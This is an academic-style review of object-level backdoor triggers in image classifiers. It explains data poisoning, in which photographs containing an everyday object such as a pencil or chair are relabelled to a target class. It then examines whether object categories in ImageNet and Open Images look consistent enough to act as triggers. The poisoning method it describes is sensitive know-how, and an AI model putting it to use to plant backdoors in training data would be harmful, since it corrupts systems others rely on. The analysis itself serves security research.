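# Within-class visual variation and object-level backdoor triggers in image datasets

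## Backdoors triggered by ordinary objects

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "table" or "chair". Developers train it on many labelled photographs instead of writing rules for each label. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its answers mostly match the labels, so anyone who can alter the photographs or labels can alter the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls an attack *data poisoning* when an adversary controls part of the training data.

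Such an attacker can aim to create a *backdoor*. A backdoored classifier behaves normally on ordinary pictures, but gives a wrong answer chosen by the attacker (the *target label*) whenever a particular thing (the *trigger*) appears in the picture. In the early experiments, from 2017, the trigger was usually a small mark that researchers edited into the images. Later work used real objects in front of the camera. *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) proposes that public image collections already contain usable triggers. These *natural backdoor* triggers are whole categories of everyday object, such as jeans or chairs, that happen to appear in photographs beside many other things. The proposal works only if different pairs of jeans look enough alike, which the paper assumes in a footnote.

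### Pencils, tables and chairs

In their example, a dataset has many photographs of tables, some with a pencil on the table. The attacker changes the label of the pencil photographs from "table" to "chair" without altering any pixels or other labels. None of the photographs needs to contain a chair. The mislabeled photographs are called *poisoned images*, and the rest are clean.

This collection contains two groups of pictures that look much the same. Both show flat tops and legs, so a model can't use those features to decide when to answer "chair", but it can use the pencil. Training therefore favours changes to the parameters that make a pencil count towards "chair". If the attack works, the model will later answer "chair" for a photograph of a table it has never seen, because a pencil is lying on it.

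So far the model could equally have learned the narrower rule that a table with a pencil on it is a chair, while a notebook with a pencil on it is still a notebook. In a fuller version of the example, Wenger and colleagues use desks, notebooks and glasses, each photographed with and without a pencil, and give every picture that contains a pencil the same target label. The pencil is then the obvious feature the poisoned images share.

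The attacker supplies images and labels and has no other access to the model. Someone who looked through the poisoned images would quickly notice the wrong labels. The paper acknowledges this but argues that modern training sets are too large for manual checking to be a workable defence.

### The training objective

Write $F_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. Let there be $n$ clean images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and $m$ poisoned images $x'_j$, all with the target label $t$. Training looks for the parameters that give the smallest value of a sum with two parts:

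$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(F_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\big(F_\theta(x'_j),\, t\big)$$

The loss function $\ell$ measures how badly the model's answer fits the label. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) calls the first sum the "clean loss" and the second the "attack loss". It uses cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. If the model gives "chair" a probability of 5 percent for a table with a pencil on it, that image adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the attack loss. If training raises the probability to 90 percent, the image adds only about 0.1.

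A model that ignored pencils could not make both sums small, because it would give much the same answer for the bare table and for the table with the pencil.

The formula contains only images and labels, with no term specifying that the attacker's intended trigger is a pencil. The model receives only pixels, so "pencil" becomes the trigger only if the pixels of the various pencils have enough in common for the model to learn.

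The *injection rate* is the poisoned share of the training set, $r = m/(n+m)$. With 800 clean images and 200 poisoned ones it is 0.2. It also sets the balance between the two sums, as one can see by dividing the whole objective by $n+m$:

average loss = (1 − r) × average clean loss + r × average attack loss

At an injection rate of 0.2, then, the average attack loss has a quarter of the weight of the average clean loss. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), whose attack NIST lists as the first backdoor poisoning attack, instead picks a fraction of the training images and adds altered copies of them to the original set. With 800 originals and a fraction of 0.25, this adds 200 copies, so the injection rate in the sense above is again 0.2. The two figures are close at low rates, but it is worth checking which definition each paper uses before comparing their results.

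### Measuring a backdoor

*Clean accuracy* is the share of test images without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. It matters to the attacker because users are likely to check it. In the setting that Gu and colleagues describe, the user tests the model on a private set of ordinary images and rejects it if its accuracy falls below a threshold, so a backdoor that lowers accuracy too far would never be used. Clean accuracy has to be compared with what the model would achieve without the attack, since 70 percent may be a heavy loss on an easy task and no loss on a hard one. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists the change in clean accuracy caused by an attack as a separate measure.

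*Attack success rate* is the share of test images containing the trigger that the model assigns the target label. In the 2022 paper, Wenger and colleagues call it "trigger accuracy", which is slightly confusing because a high value means the model is usually wrong. Including test images whose true label is the target label can inflate the rate. With ten equally common classes, a classifier with no backdoor would score up to 10 percent by labeling those images correctly.

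Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, give a formal definition that is useful once the trigger is something looser than a pattern of pixels. In their notation the attacker has a key $k$ and a function $\Sigma$ that turns the key into a set of images $\Sigma(k)$, namely all the images that should set off the backdoor. The attack success rate is the probability

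$$\Pr\big(F_\theta(x) = t\big) \quad \text{for } x \in \Sigma(k),$$

and they give "above 90 percent" as an example of a high value. The result depends on what the set contains. If the key is one particular pencil, the set contains pictures of that pencil. If the key is pencils in general, the set contains pictures of all sorts of pencils, and the rate becomes an average over them. A rate of 70 percent might then mean that every pencil works about 70 percent of the time. It might also mean that yellow pencils, which happen to make up 70 percent of the test images, always work and the others never do. The single number cannot distinguish these cases.

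### Patterns, objects and categories

In *BadNets* the trigger is a fixed pixel pattern. Gu and colleagues brightened the same pixel, or the same small group of pixels, in the lower right corner of each handwritten digit they poisoned, after checking that this corner is dark in every ordinary image. In a second experiment, on photographs of traffic signs, they pasted in a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. They scaled the pasted picture in proportion to the sign, so its size varies between photographs, but it is always a copy of the same original.

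A trigger can also be one particular physical object. Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a face recognition system and a pair of reading glasses. The system should give the target label to anyone wearing that pair, from various camera angles, but not to anyone wearing a different pair. For their 2020 study, Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with each of seven objects, including a bandana and a pair of sunglasses. They also put a yellow smiley sticker on nine kinds of object, including backpacks, coffee mugs and tennis balls, and took 40 photographs of each kind. The angle, distance and background can change between such pictures, but the researchers used the same sticker throughout.

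One experiment used both a digital and a physical trigger. Gu and colleagues trained their model on images with yellow squares edited in, then tested it on a photograph of a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it note stuck to it. A Post-it note closely resembles a plain yellow square, so the physical trigger differed little from the pixel pattern used in training.

An *object-level trigger* is a whole category of object, such as any pencil, any chair or any pair of jeans. Photographing one object next to many others is slow. Wenger and colleagues report that the earlier face dataset took months to put together, even though it had only ten classes and about 3,000 images. Using a category that already appears beside other objects in a public dataset avoids this work, but the individual objects were not chosen as triggers. If the category is pencils, the poisoned images share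 the label "pencil", and how much else they share depends on which pencils people happened to own and photograph.

The field's usual terms do not mark this difference. Abbasi and colleagues use "semantic" for triggers that are natural attributes or accessories, such as glasses, but do not distinguish one pair of glasses from glasses in general. NIST defines a backdoor pattern as a transformation or insertion that someone applies to a data sample. That definition fits an edited mark well, but it fits poorly when the trigger is a pencil that was already on the table. Editing also lets the researcher run the model on both the original and the edited image, whereas a photograph that always had a pencil in it has no matching version without one.

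### The consistency assumption

Wenger and colleagues looked for natural triggers in two public collections, ImageNet and Open Images. ImageNet, long the standard test of image classifiers, has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training photographs, each with one official label. Open Images consists of pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with 9.2 million in the version described in *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018). Photographs in both collections often show several objects. The Open Images paper reports an average of eight annotated objects per image. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's validation images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and found that a third need more than one label. One picture officially labelled only "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a sweatshirt and a mobile phone.

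So there are many photographs in which one object could act as a trigger for another. The 2022 paper briefly addresses, in two places, whether the trigger objects look alike. Section 3, which sets out what a physical backdoor needs, states that the instances of the trigger object in the poisoned images "must share some level of consistency". An *instance* is one particular object of a category, such as one particular pencil. The paper concludes that someone has to select the poisoned images carefully.

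The other place is footnote 5, in section 4. That section describes an automatic search that treats each category as a single point in a network and links categories that appear in the same photographs. All pictures with jeans in them are represented by the same point, whatever the jeans look like. In the footnote to this step, the authors state that they are "implicitly assuming that all instances of a particular object are fairly consistent visually". They add that their experiments show the assumption holds.

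The footnote's requirement is much stronger than section 3's. Section 3 requires some consistency among the images that end up in the poisoned set, which a careful person could achieve by removing the odd ones. The footnote requires consistency across all instances of an object, but the search counts how often objects appear together and ignores their appearance. Neither passage specifies how much similarity is enough or how to measure it.

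Classifiers learn to give very different pencils the same label, so a backdoor might similarly learn to treat varied objects of one class as the same trigger. But unlike a sticker, which looks the same every time, a chair may be a throne or a folding stool. Do the chairs in a large dataset look enough alike to work as one trigger, and if not, how much less effective is the attack?

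## What it means for an object category to look consistent

Two photographs labelled "chair" can differ because the camera moved, because they show different chairs, or because one has no chair. A backdoor may work much better under some of these differences than others, so it helps to separate them before asking how alike the chairs are.

### Sources of variation

Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, listed sixteen ways in which a picture can differ from typical pictures of its class. For each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, an annotator compared the picture with three typical ones and ticked every difference that applied. The typical pictures were those that ResNet-50, a standard classifier, labelled correctly with the most confidence.

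Eight of the sixteen differences can arise when someone photographs the same object again. The object can face another way or stand elsewhere in the frame. The edge of the picture, another object or a hand can hide part of it. It can look larger or smaller, and the light can be brighter or darker. Even photos of a single sticker vary in all these ways. Two more differences are in the surroundings (the background and other prominent objects), and one is in the style of the image, which may be a sketch, for example. An attacker has to accept varied surroundings because the chair is supposed to work as a trigger beside a lamp, a book or a tent.

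Colour, shape, texture and pattern mostly vary between instances, as with a yellow pencil and a red one, but they can also change within a single instance. The list's example of a different texture is a shorn sheep, and the same sheep can appear in one image before shearing and in another after it.

The last difference is the subtype, listed as "subcategory" with the example of a minivan among cars. Subtypes deserve separate treatment because there may be gaps between them. Jeans vary continuously from pale to dark blue, so a model trained on both ends may well handle the shades in between. Office chairs and deckchairs aren't connected by the same kind of continuous range, and a model may learn little about deckchairs from a thousand pictures of office chairs.

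Psychological research offers some support for the idea that members of an everyday category look alike. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, argued that people divide concrete objects most naturally at one "basic" level, where categories differ most from one another. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) summarise it as the most inclusive level at which people can still identify a general shape for the members. "Chair" is a basic category, whereas "furniture" is too broad to have a typical outline. Many dataset labels are everyday words like "chair", so their members may well share a rough shape. But a shape that people recognise from any side can still produce very different images, and objects that share it can differ in colour and material. The most natural level also depends on expertise, as Tanaka and Taylor found that experts distinguish the narrower categories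 in their own field as sharply as the basic ones.

Wrong labels add another kind of variation. Volkov and colleagues list label errors, missing labels and overlapping classes among ImageNet's known faults. Annotators for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) relabelled images from 625 ImageNet classes and found that about 5 percent fitted no ImageNet class.

A natural backdoor also depends on accurate labels for the trigger object. If the trigger is a chair and an image is wrongly labeled as containing one, the poisoned image has no trigger. If a chair is present but unlabeled, the image stays in the clean set with its correct class label, and training on it weakens the link between chairs and the target label.

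For ImageNet, Wenger and colleagues took these labels from another group's recognition model. To choose a confidence cut-off for the model, they labelled 20 random images by hand. At that cut-off, the model recorded 14 objects wrongly and missed 16 in those images. If a trigger fails because of such errors, the failure is not evidence of how similar the real instances look.

### Three meanings of "visually consistent"

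On the strictest reading of the footnote, the trigger must have nearly the same pixels in every picture. The edited corner pattern in *BadNets* meets this standard exactly, but hardly any photographed object does. For example, if a fence of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts sideways by one pixel, every pixel in it switches between black and white. The pixel difference is then as large as possible, though nobody would notice the change.

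Triggers don't need to have identical pixels in every image. The smiley sticker from the 2020 study reached a trigger accuracy of 84 percent, although its pixels differed between photographs.

A looser meaning of consistency depends on how a classifier represents images. The classifier first turns a picture into a list of numbers called a *feature vector* (2,048 numbers in ResNet-50), and its last layer turns that vector into a label. Chairs are consistent in this sense if their vectors lie close together in *feature space*, the space that contains these vectors. An ordinary photograph and a nearly identical copy usually get nearly identical vectors. But pictures with similar vectors can look different, because a good model can give similar vectors to a chair seen from the front and from the side.

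Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lilith* that two triggers can look alike as images but have different effects inside the model.

In the loosest sense, an object category looks consistent if its instances share a feature that the model can learn from the examples it has. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) defines a feature as any function that takes an image and returns 1 or 0. Every trigger therefore corresponds to a feature that returns 1 when the trigger is present. This definition alone is too broad, since "contains a pencil or a giraffe" is also a feature, so the model must also be able to learn the feature from a limited number of images.

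Khaddaj and colleagues have a way to measure that. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average score for the recorded label on unseen pictures with feature $\phi$, when the training set contains exactly $k$ other pictures with that feature. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

They note that one more picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves a model's accuracy on that breed, while one more picture containing "sky" or "grass" changes much less. They estimated the curve for a small red square by training 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned dataset. The curve for chairs would presumably climb more slowly, but it could still reach a high value with enough pictures. On this reading, consistency depends partly on the number of examples.

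Chairs meet the loosest standard of consistency if the vectors of chair pictures are close together and the vectors of pictures without chairs lie elsewhere, because a model can then separate the two groups. But a model can also learn a feature from pictures whose vectors are far apart.

A trigger only has to meet this loosest standard. The training objective favours any rule that fits the labels, however much the chairs differ. But the rule has to rest on something that new chairs also have, not just fit the poisoned images. A large network can memorise each of those images by some accidental detail, such as a stain on the carpet, which lowers the attack loss without helping it recognise new chairs.

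A category can look consistent without a single visible attribute that all its members share. Rosch and Mervis describe categories held together by *family resemblance*, in which the most typical members share the most attributes with other members. A kitchen chair and an armchair both have a back and legs, and an armchair and a beanbag both have padding, but the kitchen chair and the beanbag have almost nothing visible in common. A network can learn such a combination of attributes, but it will probably need examples of each kind of member.

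### Measuring similarity

Researchers usually measure closeness in feature space, which takes only a trained model and some pictures. The standard tool is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a category whose $n$ pictures have feature vectors $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the mean pairwise cosine similarity averages this over every pair:

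$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(z_i, z_j)$$

Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023), in *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, estimated how consistent a category looks by comparing random pairs of its pictures. They expected a high score for stop signs, which are mostly red and similar in shape, and a lower one for chairs. In the model whose results they plotted, stop signs scored highest and a control set of random pictures scored lowest. The researchers selected the pictures for each class by hand and tried to keep the backgrounds within a class similar, so the scores may be higher than an ordinary collection would give. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) applies the same measure to whole datasets, using feature vectors from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions.

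A mean cosine of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated pictures are in the same model. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, therefore compare two averages. They take the distance between two pictures to be one minus their cosine similarity. Then $\bar{d}_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between pictures of the same class, $\bar{d}_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all pictures, and

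$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar{d}_{\text{within}}}{\bar{d}_{\text{total}}}$$

A value near 0 means that pictures of one class are about as far apart as any others. A value of 1 means that all the pictures of a class point in exactly the same direction.

For two particular classes $a$ and $b$, one can instead divide the spread of class $a$ by the distance between the class averages $c_a$ and $c_b$:

$$\text{relative spread} = \frac{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z_i - c_a \rVert^2}}{\lVert c_a - c_b \rVert}$$

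Even this ratio leaves out the direction of the spread. If chairs vary along the line towards desks, some will end up among the desks, but the model can ignore variation at right angles to that line. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) uses a theory of learning from few examples in which a model generalises better when the class averages are far apart relative to the spread, the spread covers many dimensions, and little of it lies along the line between the averages. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) also gives separate figures for a class's total spread and the fraction of it that lies along a given class-average direction.

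### Stickers and chairs in two dimensions

Suppose a model's feature vectors have only two numbers and all have length 1, so that an angle is enough to describe each vector. In one dataset, three photographs of a sticker lie at 0, 5 and 10 degrees. In another, three photographs of different chairs lie at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. In both datasets, photographs of desks without the trigger all lie at 110 degrees.

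The cosines of the three chair pairs are 0.77, 0.77 and 0.17, with a mean of 0.57. The stickers have a mean of 0.99.

| | Stickers | Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | 0°, 5°, 10° | 0°, 40°, 80° |
| Mean pairwise cosine | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Spread relative to distance from desks | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Average direction | 5° | 40° |
| Largest angle from the average | 5° | 40° |

The chairs can work as a trigger even though they look like a poor one on these measures. Every chair lies within 40 degrees of the chairs' average direction, so its cosine with that direction is at least 0.77. The model can therefore give the target label to any picture whose cosine with that direction is above 0.75. This rule catches all three chairs. The desks, 70 degrees away, have a cosine of 0.34 and keep their own label.

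The chair at 80 degrees is much closer to the desks (cosine 0.87) than to the chair at 0 degrees (0.17). The rule still works because it compares each picture with the average direction rather than comparing chairs with each other.

The rule works only if no other objects lie between the chairs. If a clean photograph of a stool lies at 60 degrees, its cosine with the average direction is 0.94, higher than for two of the three chairs, so no cut-off along that direction can include every chair and exclude the stool. The rule also depends on which chairs appear in the poisoned images. If those images contained only the chairs at 0 and 40 degrees, the average would lie at 20 degrees, and the chair at 80 degrees would miss the cut-off with a cosine of 0.5.

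Real photographs are somewhat like the chairs. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, found many pairs of pictures from the same class that were less alike than some pairs from different classes. Some cats, for instance, were closer to a dog than to another cat. Yet sorting cats from dogs with CLIP's feature vectors was 84.2 percent accurate with one labelled example per class and 99.7 percent accurate with sixteen. The feature vector of a single cat picture also reflects details such as a sofa, a pose and a style of photography, and averaging the vectors of sixteen pictures mostly removes the effect of these details.

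Cats and dogs are an easy case. Comparing pictures with CLIP's class averages gave a mean accuracy of 43.4 percent with one example and 73.5 percent with sixteen across eleven datasets, many with more and finer classes. The animal is also the main subject of its photograph, while a trigger often isn't. In another test, Herzog and Wang kept only the directions along which ImageNet's class names vary most. This improved searches for pictures of the same class by an average of 5.6 and 5.8 points for two related models. With CLIP, though, it made searches of driving scenes worse, by 2.3 points for weather and 1.0 for time of day. The directions that best describe the main object left out some information about the rest of the scene. The mean similarity of pictures labelled "doormat" may therefore be a poor guide to doormats that lie under dogs.

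### Why the model matters

Stretching the two-dimensional plane threefold along the 40-degree line moves the chairs at 0 and 80 degrees to about 24 and 56 degrees, and raises the mean pairwise cosine among all the chairs from 0.57 to 0.93. If the next layer gives that direction a third of its former weight, the model's answers stay the same. The chairs have therefore become very consistent by the usual measure without any change in the photographs or the model's behaviour.

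Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that cosine similarities can be arbitrary in some simple linear models. In other cases, the similarities depend on the penalties that developers used to keep the model's parameters small. They warn that larger networks combine several such penalties, with unintended effects on the cosine similarities.

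Kornblith and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the same ImageNet photographs with nine versions of the training objective, eight times each. Average accuracy stayed between 77.0 and 77.9 percent, but $R^2$, computed just before the last layer, ranged from 0.349 with the ordinary cross-entropy loss to 0.845 with squared error. A claim about how similar ImageNet classes are is therefore incomplete without the model and the layer, and it is safer to compare categories within one model than to read much into a single score.

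Poisoned training also changes the model. Wenger and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and retrained its last three layers on the poisoned data. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, changing the training objective mainly affected the last few layers. Similarity measured in an off-the-shelf model therefore describes only the state before poisoned training, which may bring images of chairs much closer together.

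### Six candidate triggers

The 2022 search found jeans, chain-link fences, doormats and "website" as candidate triggers in ImageNet, and wheels, jeans and chairs in Open Images. None of these six categories has similar pixels from one photograph to the next, so it is more useful to ask what a model could learn from each.

Chain-link fence is probably the easiest example of a category that looks consistent. Most of it has the same diamond mesh, and any patch looks much like any other, so it hardly matters which part the picture shows. Blur may matter more, because photographers at a zoo focus on the animal behind the fence, which can leave the mesh out of focus.

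Jeans are nearly as promising. The ImageNet class is named "blue jean", which specifies the colour and the fabric. Cut, pose and cropping vary, but a patch of denim could be the shared feature in most pictures.

Wheels share a simple shape, a circle that looks like an ellipse from an angle, but they come in distinct subtypes. The wheel trigger's intended classes include trains, wheelchairs and skateboards, and a skateboard's wheels may be only a few pixels across. Skateboards are also hard to photograph without their wheels, so some of the clean pictures probably contain unlabelled wheels.

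For chairs, the larger problem may be that the affected classes include similar objects, such as benches, loveseats and stools. Clean pictures of these have to keep their own labels, although they show seats, legs and often backs. Each is a real version of the stool at 60 degrees. A model might still separate them from chairs, since ordinary classifiers can tell chairs from benches, but it needs a finer rule than "something to sit on".

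A doormat is a flat rectangle that can have any colour, pattern or greeting. It is called a doormat because of where people put it, and the same mat in a living room would be called a rug. Seven of the nine classes listed for this trigger are dog breeds, so the images will often show a dog on the mat.

Websites vary the most, because a web page can show anything. The search found 111 classes that both "website" and "chain link fence" could affect, most of them animals. Wenger and colleagues suggest that the dataset contains pictures of animals taken from websites as well as pictures of animals behind fences. The website pictures may share lettering, a border or a flat background. A model could learn any of these as the trigger, which would then correspond only loosely to the word "website".

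The trigger labels for all the ImageNet candidates came from a recognition model. In every picture counted as containing a fence, for example, the model had detected something fence-like with high confidence. Apart from the model's errors, then, these instances share something a network can learn. But ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs of each class, usually with the object as the main subject. A ten-class backdoor dataset that just met the 2022 paper's minimum of 50 poisoned images per class would have 500 pictures of the trigger, with it beside or behind something else.

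### The argument in premises

The case for natural triggers, as the footnote implies it, runs as follows:

1. A category can serve as a trigger only if its instances look consistent.
2. Categories in large image datasets do look consistent.
3. So a category in a large dataset can be a reliable trigger.

"Consistent" has to mean the same thing in both premises. If it means having similar pixels, both premises are false. If it means being close together in feature space, researchers can test the second premise by measurement, but the first is doubtful, because images of chairs can be scattered in that space and still share a direction. If it means sharing a feature the model can learn from the available examples, the first premise is almost true by definition, and the second is the hard one to settle.

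The experiments the footnote appeals to fit only this last meaning. A backdoor that works on new pictures is evidence that the model learned something the poisoned images share, but this doesn't imply that the instances look alike or that what they share is the object named in the label.

The argument also has a gap, because in the first premise consistency is necessary for a trigger, but the conclusion follows only if it is sufficient. A version without the gap would be that a new instance of a category will usually produce the target label if the category's instances share a feature that the model can learn from the poisoned images, and if clean images rarely have that feature. Chairs may vary too much to meet the first condition, and the second may fail if clean images include stools with the same feature.

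## How uniform categories in ImageNet and Open Images are

Researchers can test the second premise, that categories in large datasets look consistent, without training a backdoor. Variation within a class also affects ordinary classifiers, so researchers have studied it separately from backdoors, nearly always in ImageNet. Photographs in one ImageNet class differ a good deal from each other, though less than objects of that kind differ outside the dataset.

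### How labels draw the categories

A category's label limits how much its images can vary. ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, or *synsets*, arranged from general to specific. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) introduced the collection in *ImageNet* with 5,247 synsets, including 147 categories of dog and 197 synsets under furniture. They contrasted it with the ESP game, in which two players label the same picture independently and try to match as many words as possible before time runs out. Players mostly chose everyday words such as "bird", while ImageNet has far more pictures under narrower names.

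The 1,000-class version of ImageNet that the backdoor work used similarly has no class for chairs in general, only particular kinds such as barber chairs, folding chairs, rocking chairs and thrones. It has "car wheel" but no plain "wheel". The version of Open Images from the same work has 483 classes, including "chair" and "wheel". Its "chair" class covers both folding chairs and thrones.

Some ImageNet classes are broad, such as "website". WordNet also divides things unevenly. *BREEDS* (2020), which merges ImageNet classes into broader ones to test classifiers on unfamiliar subtypes, points out that WordNet is a hierarchy of word meanings rather than of objects. Types of bread and species of mammal can therefore have similar positions in it, although mammal species presumably differ much more in appearance than breads do.

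A small calculation shows what merging narrow classes does to the average similarity. Suppose a broad class has $K$ equally common subtypes. Two pictures of the same subtype have a mean cosine similarity of $s_{\text{same}}$, and two pictures of different subtypes have $s_{\text{diff}}$. A random pair shows the same subtype with probability $1/K$, so for a large class

$$\bar{s} \approx \frac{1}{K}\, s_{\text{same}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) s_{\text{diff}}$$

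If a broad class contains four equally common kinds of chair, and we assume a similarity of 0.7 between pictures of the same kind and 0.5 between pictures of different kinds (both values are invented), the mean similarity is 0.55. But the kinds are unlikely to be equally common. If 85 percent of the pictures show dining chairs and each of the other three kinds makes up 5 percent, a random pair shows the same kind about 73 percent of the time, and the mean rises to 0.65. The rare kinds barely affect the mean, however different they look, so a broad label can cover a fairly uniform set of pictures if people mostly photograph one kind.

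### How people chose the photographs

Deng and colleagues wanted ImageNet to show objects with "variable appearances, positions, view points, poses", along with clutter and objects that partly hide one another. They queried several search engines in English, Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, and collected more than 10,000 candidate pictures per synset on average. Paid workers then checked whether each picture contained the object, and were encouraged to accept it however cluttered the scene was.

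To measure how varied a class was, Deng and colleagues averaged all its pictures into one. If every elephant stood in the same place and faced the same way, the average would show a recognisable elephant. If the pictures had little in common, the average would be a grey blur, which compresses to a smaller file. ImageNet's average pictures of elephants, okapis, pandas and platypuses gave smaller files than those of Caltech101, an older and smaller collection.

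This is weak evidence about how different the animals look. It covers only four classes, and the test mainly detects differences in position and framing, because the average blurs as soon as one elephant stands further left than another.

*Places* (2016), which describes a large collection of scene photographs, used human judgement instead. Workers saw pairs of pictures from Places, ImageNet and SUN and chose the pair that looked most alike. Across 88 categories, such as bedroom and playground, average relative diversity was 0.83 for Places, 0.67 for ImageNet and 0.50 for SUN. So people did not find ImageNet's pictures especially uniform, but these pictures showed whole scenes, which can't be placed beside another object as a trigger.

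ImageNet's checking procedure may also have reduced the variety in the search results. A picture entered a class only if a convincing majority of workers recognised the object, and people recognise an ordinary chair more readily than a strange one. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) call an uneven choice of pictures *selection bias*, and the tendency of photographers to take pictures of an object in similar ways *capture bias*. Capture bias could make all online photographs of chairs look more alike than real chairs do, and comparing two online collections wouldn't reveal it.

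Torralba and Efros cropped the cars from photographs in five datasets and trained a classifier to identify the dataset each car came from. It was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The cars that most clearly identified ImageNet were racing cars, while those in Caltech101 were shown mostly from the side.

They also trained classifiers to find pictures containing a car, and scored them by average precision, which is high when the pictures with a car rank above those without. A classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4 on other ImageNet pictures and an average of 34.4 on five other datasets. This suggests that "car" covered a narrower range of pictures in ImageNet than in the six datasets together. But a score also depends on how easy the test pictures are. When the task was to find people, the ImageNet classifier scored higher on the other datasets (33.9 on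 average) than on ImageNet (20.7), mostly because two of the other datasets were easy.

Guessing which collection a picture came from has since become a less convincing test of content. In a later version of the test with three huge web collections, a neural network was right 84.7 percent of the time and twenty human experts only 45.4 percent. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute much of the network's success to image resolution. The collections contain pictures of different original sizes, and resizing them to a common size leaves faint traces that a network can detect. When they grouped the pictures by features from DINOv2, a model trained on pictures without labels, the groups matched the collections little better than chance.

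Their criticism concerns web-scale collections, and racing cars look different from family cars. Still, the 61 percent figure alone is poor evidence of how differently the datasets depicted cars.

Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, tested selection more directly by rebuilding ImageNet without anyone looking at the pictures. They started with LAION, a collection of 400 million captioned web pictures, and kept a picture if its caption contained the name of an ImageNet class and was close enough in meaning to WordNet's definition of that class. The second condition matters because "puma" in a caption, for example, often means the sports brand. The new dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 pictures in 915 classes.

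In almost two-thirds of the classes, the mean cosine similarity of the pictures' CLIP vectors was significantly lower in LAIONet than in ImageNet. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet and did poorly in the classes where LAIONet was more varied.

Wrong captions could produce the same pattern, since irrelevant pictures make a class look more varied. But the accuracy of CLIP, which can classify a picture by comparing it with a description of each class, differed by only 2 points between the two datasets. This makes bad labels an unlikely explanation, although CLIP may have an advantage on LAION's pictures because they had already been filtered with CLIP.

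Two further experiments support the idea that human checking made ImageNet more uniform. ImageNetV2, a later re-creation of ImageNet's test set, comes in three versions, in which an average of 73, 85 or 93 percent of workers agreed that a picture belonged to its class. The version with the least agreement had the most varied pictures and resembled LAIONet, while the versions with more agreement were closer to the original ImageNet. In the other experiment, Shirali and Hardt matched each ImageNet picture whose caption survives to the LAION picture with the most similar caption. These LAION pictures were significantly more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70 percent of the classes.

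This is the best evidence for the footnote's assumption, but it shows only that ImageNet's classes are more uniform than they would be if nobody had looked at the pictures. They may still not be uniform enough for a trigger.

### Pose, place and colour

ImageNet-X gives more detail on what varies, with annotations for sixteen kinds of difference. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that pose and background each differed from the typical pictures of the class in around 80 percent of validation images, followed by pattern and colour. They found a similar distribution in 12,000 annotated training images, so the result should hold for the pictures that a natural backdoor would draw on. However, annotators recorded whether they noticed a difference but not how large it was, so a dog facing left instead of right counts as much as one lying on its back.

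The differences also depend on the kind of object. Dogs varied more than other classes in pose and background, but less in colour, pattern, shape and subtype. The lower variation is expected because ImageNet gives each breed its own class. A single "dog" class would vary much more in all four. Clothing and household appliances varied less in pose and more in pattern and colour. Jeans presumably vary less in colour than most clothes, since the ImageNet label specifies blue.

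All these differences are among pictures that people chose to put online. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) instead paid workers to photograph objects at home, with instructions that randomly set the room (one of four), the camera angle (one of three) and the object's rotation (one of fifty). Workers received the object's name but almost never an example picture, which might have led them to choose a similar-looking object. The final test set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, including chairs, jeans, doormats and wheels.

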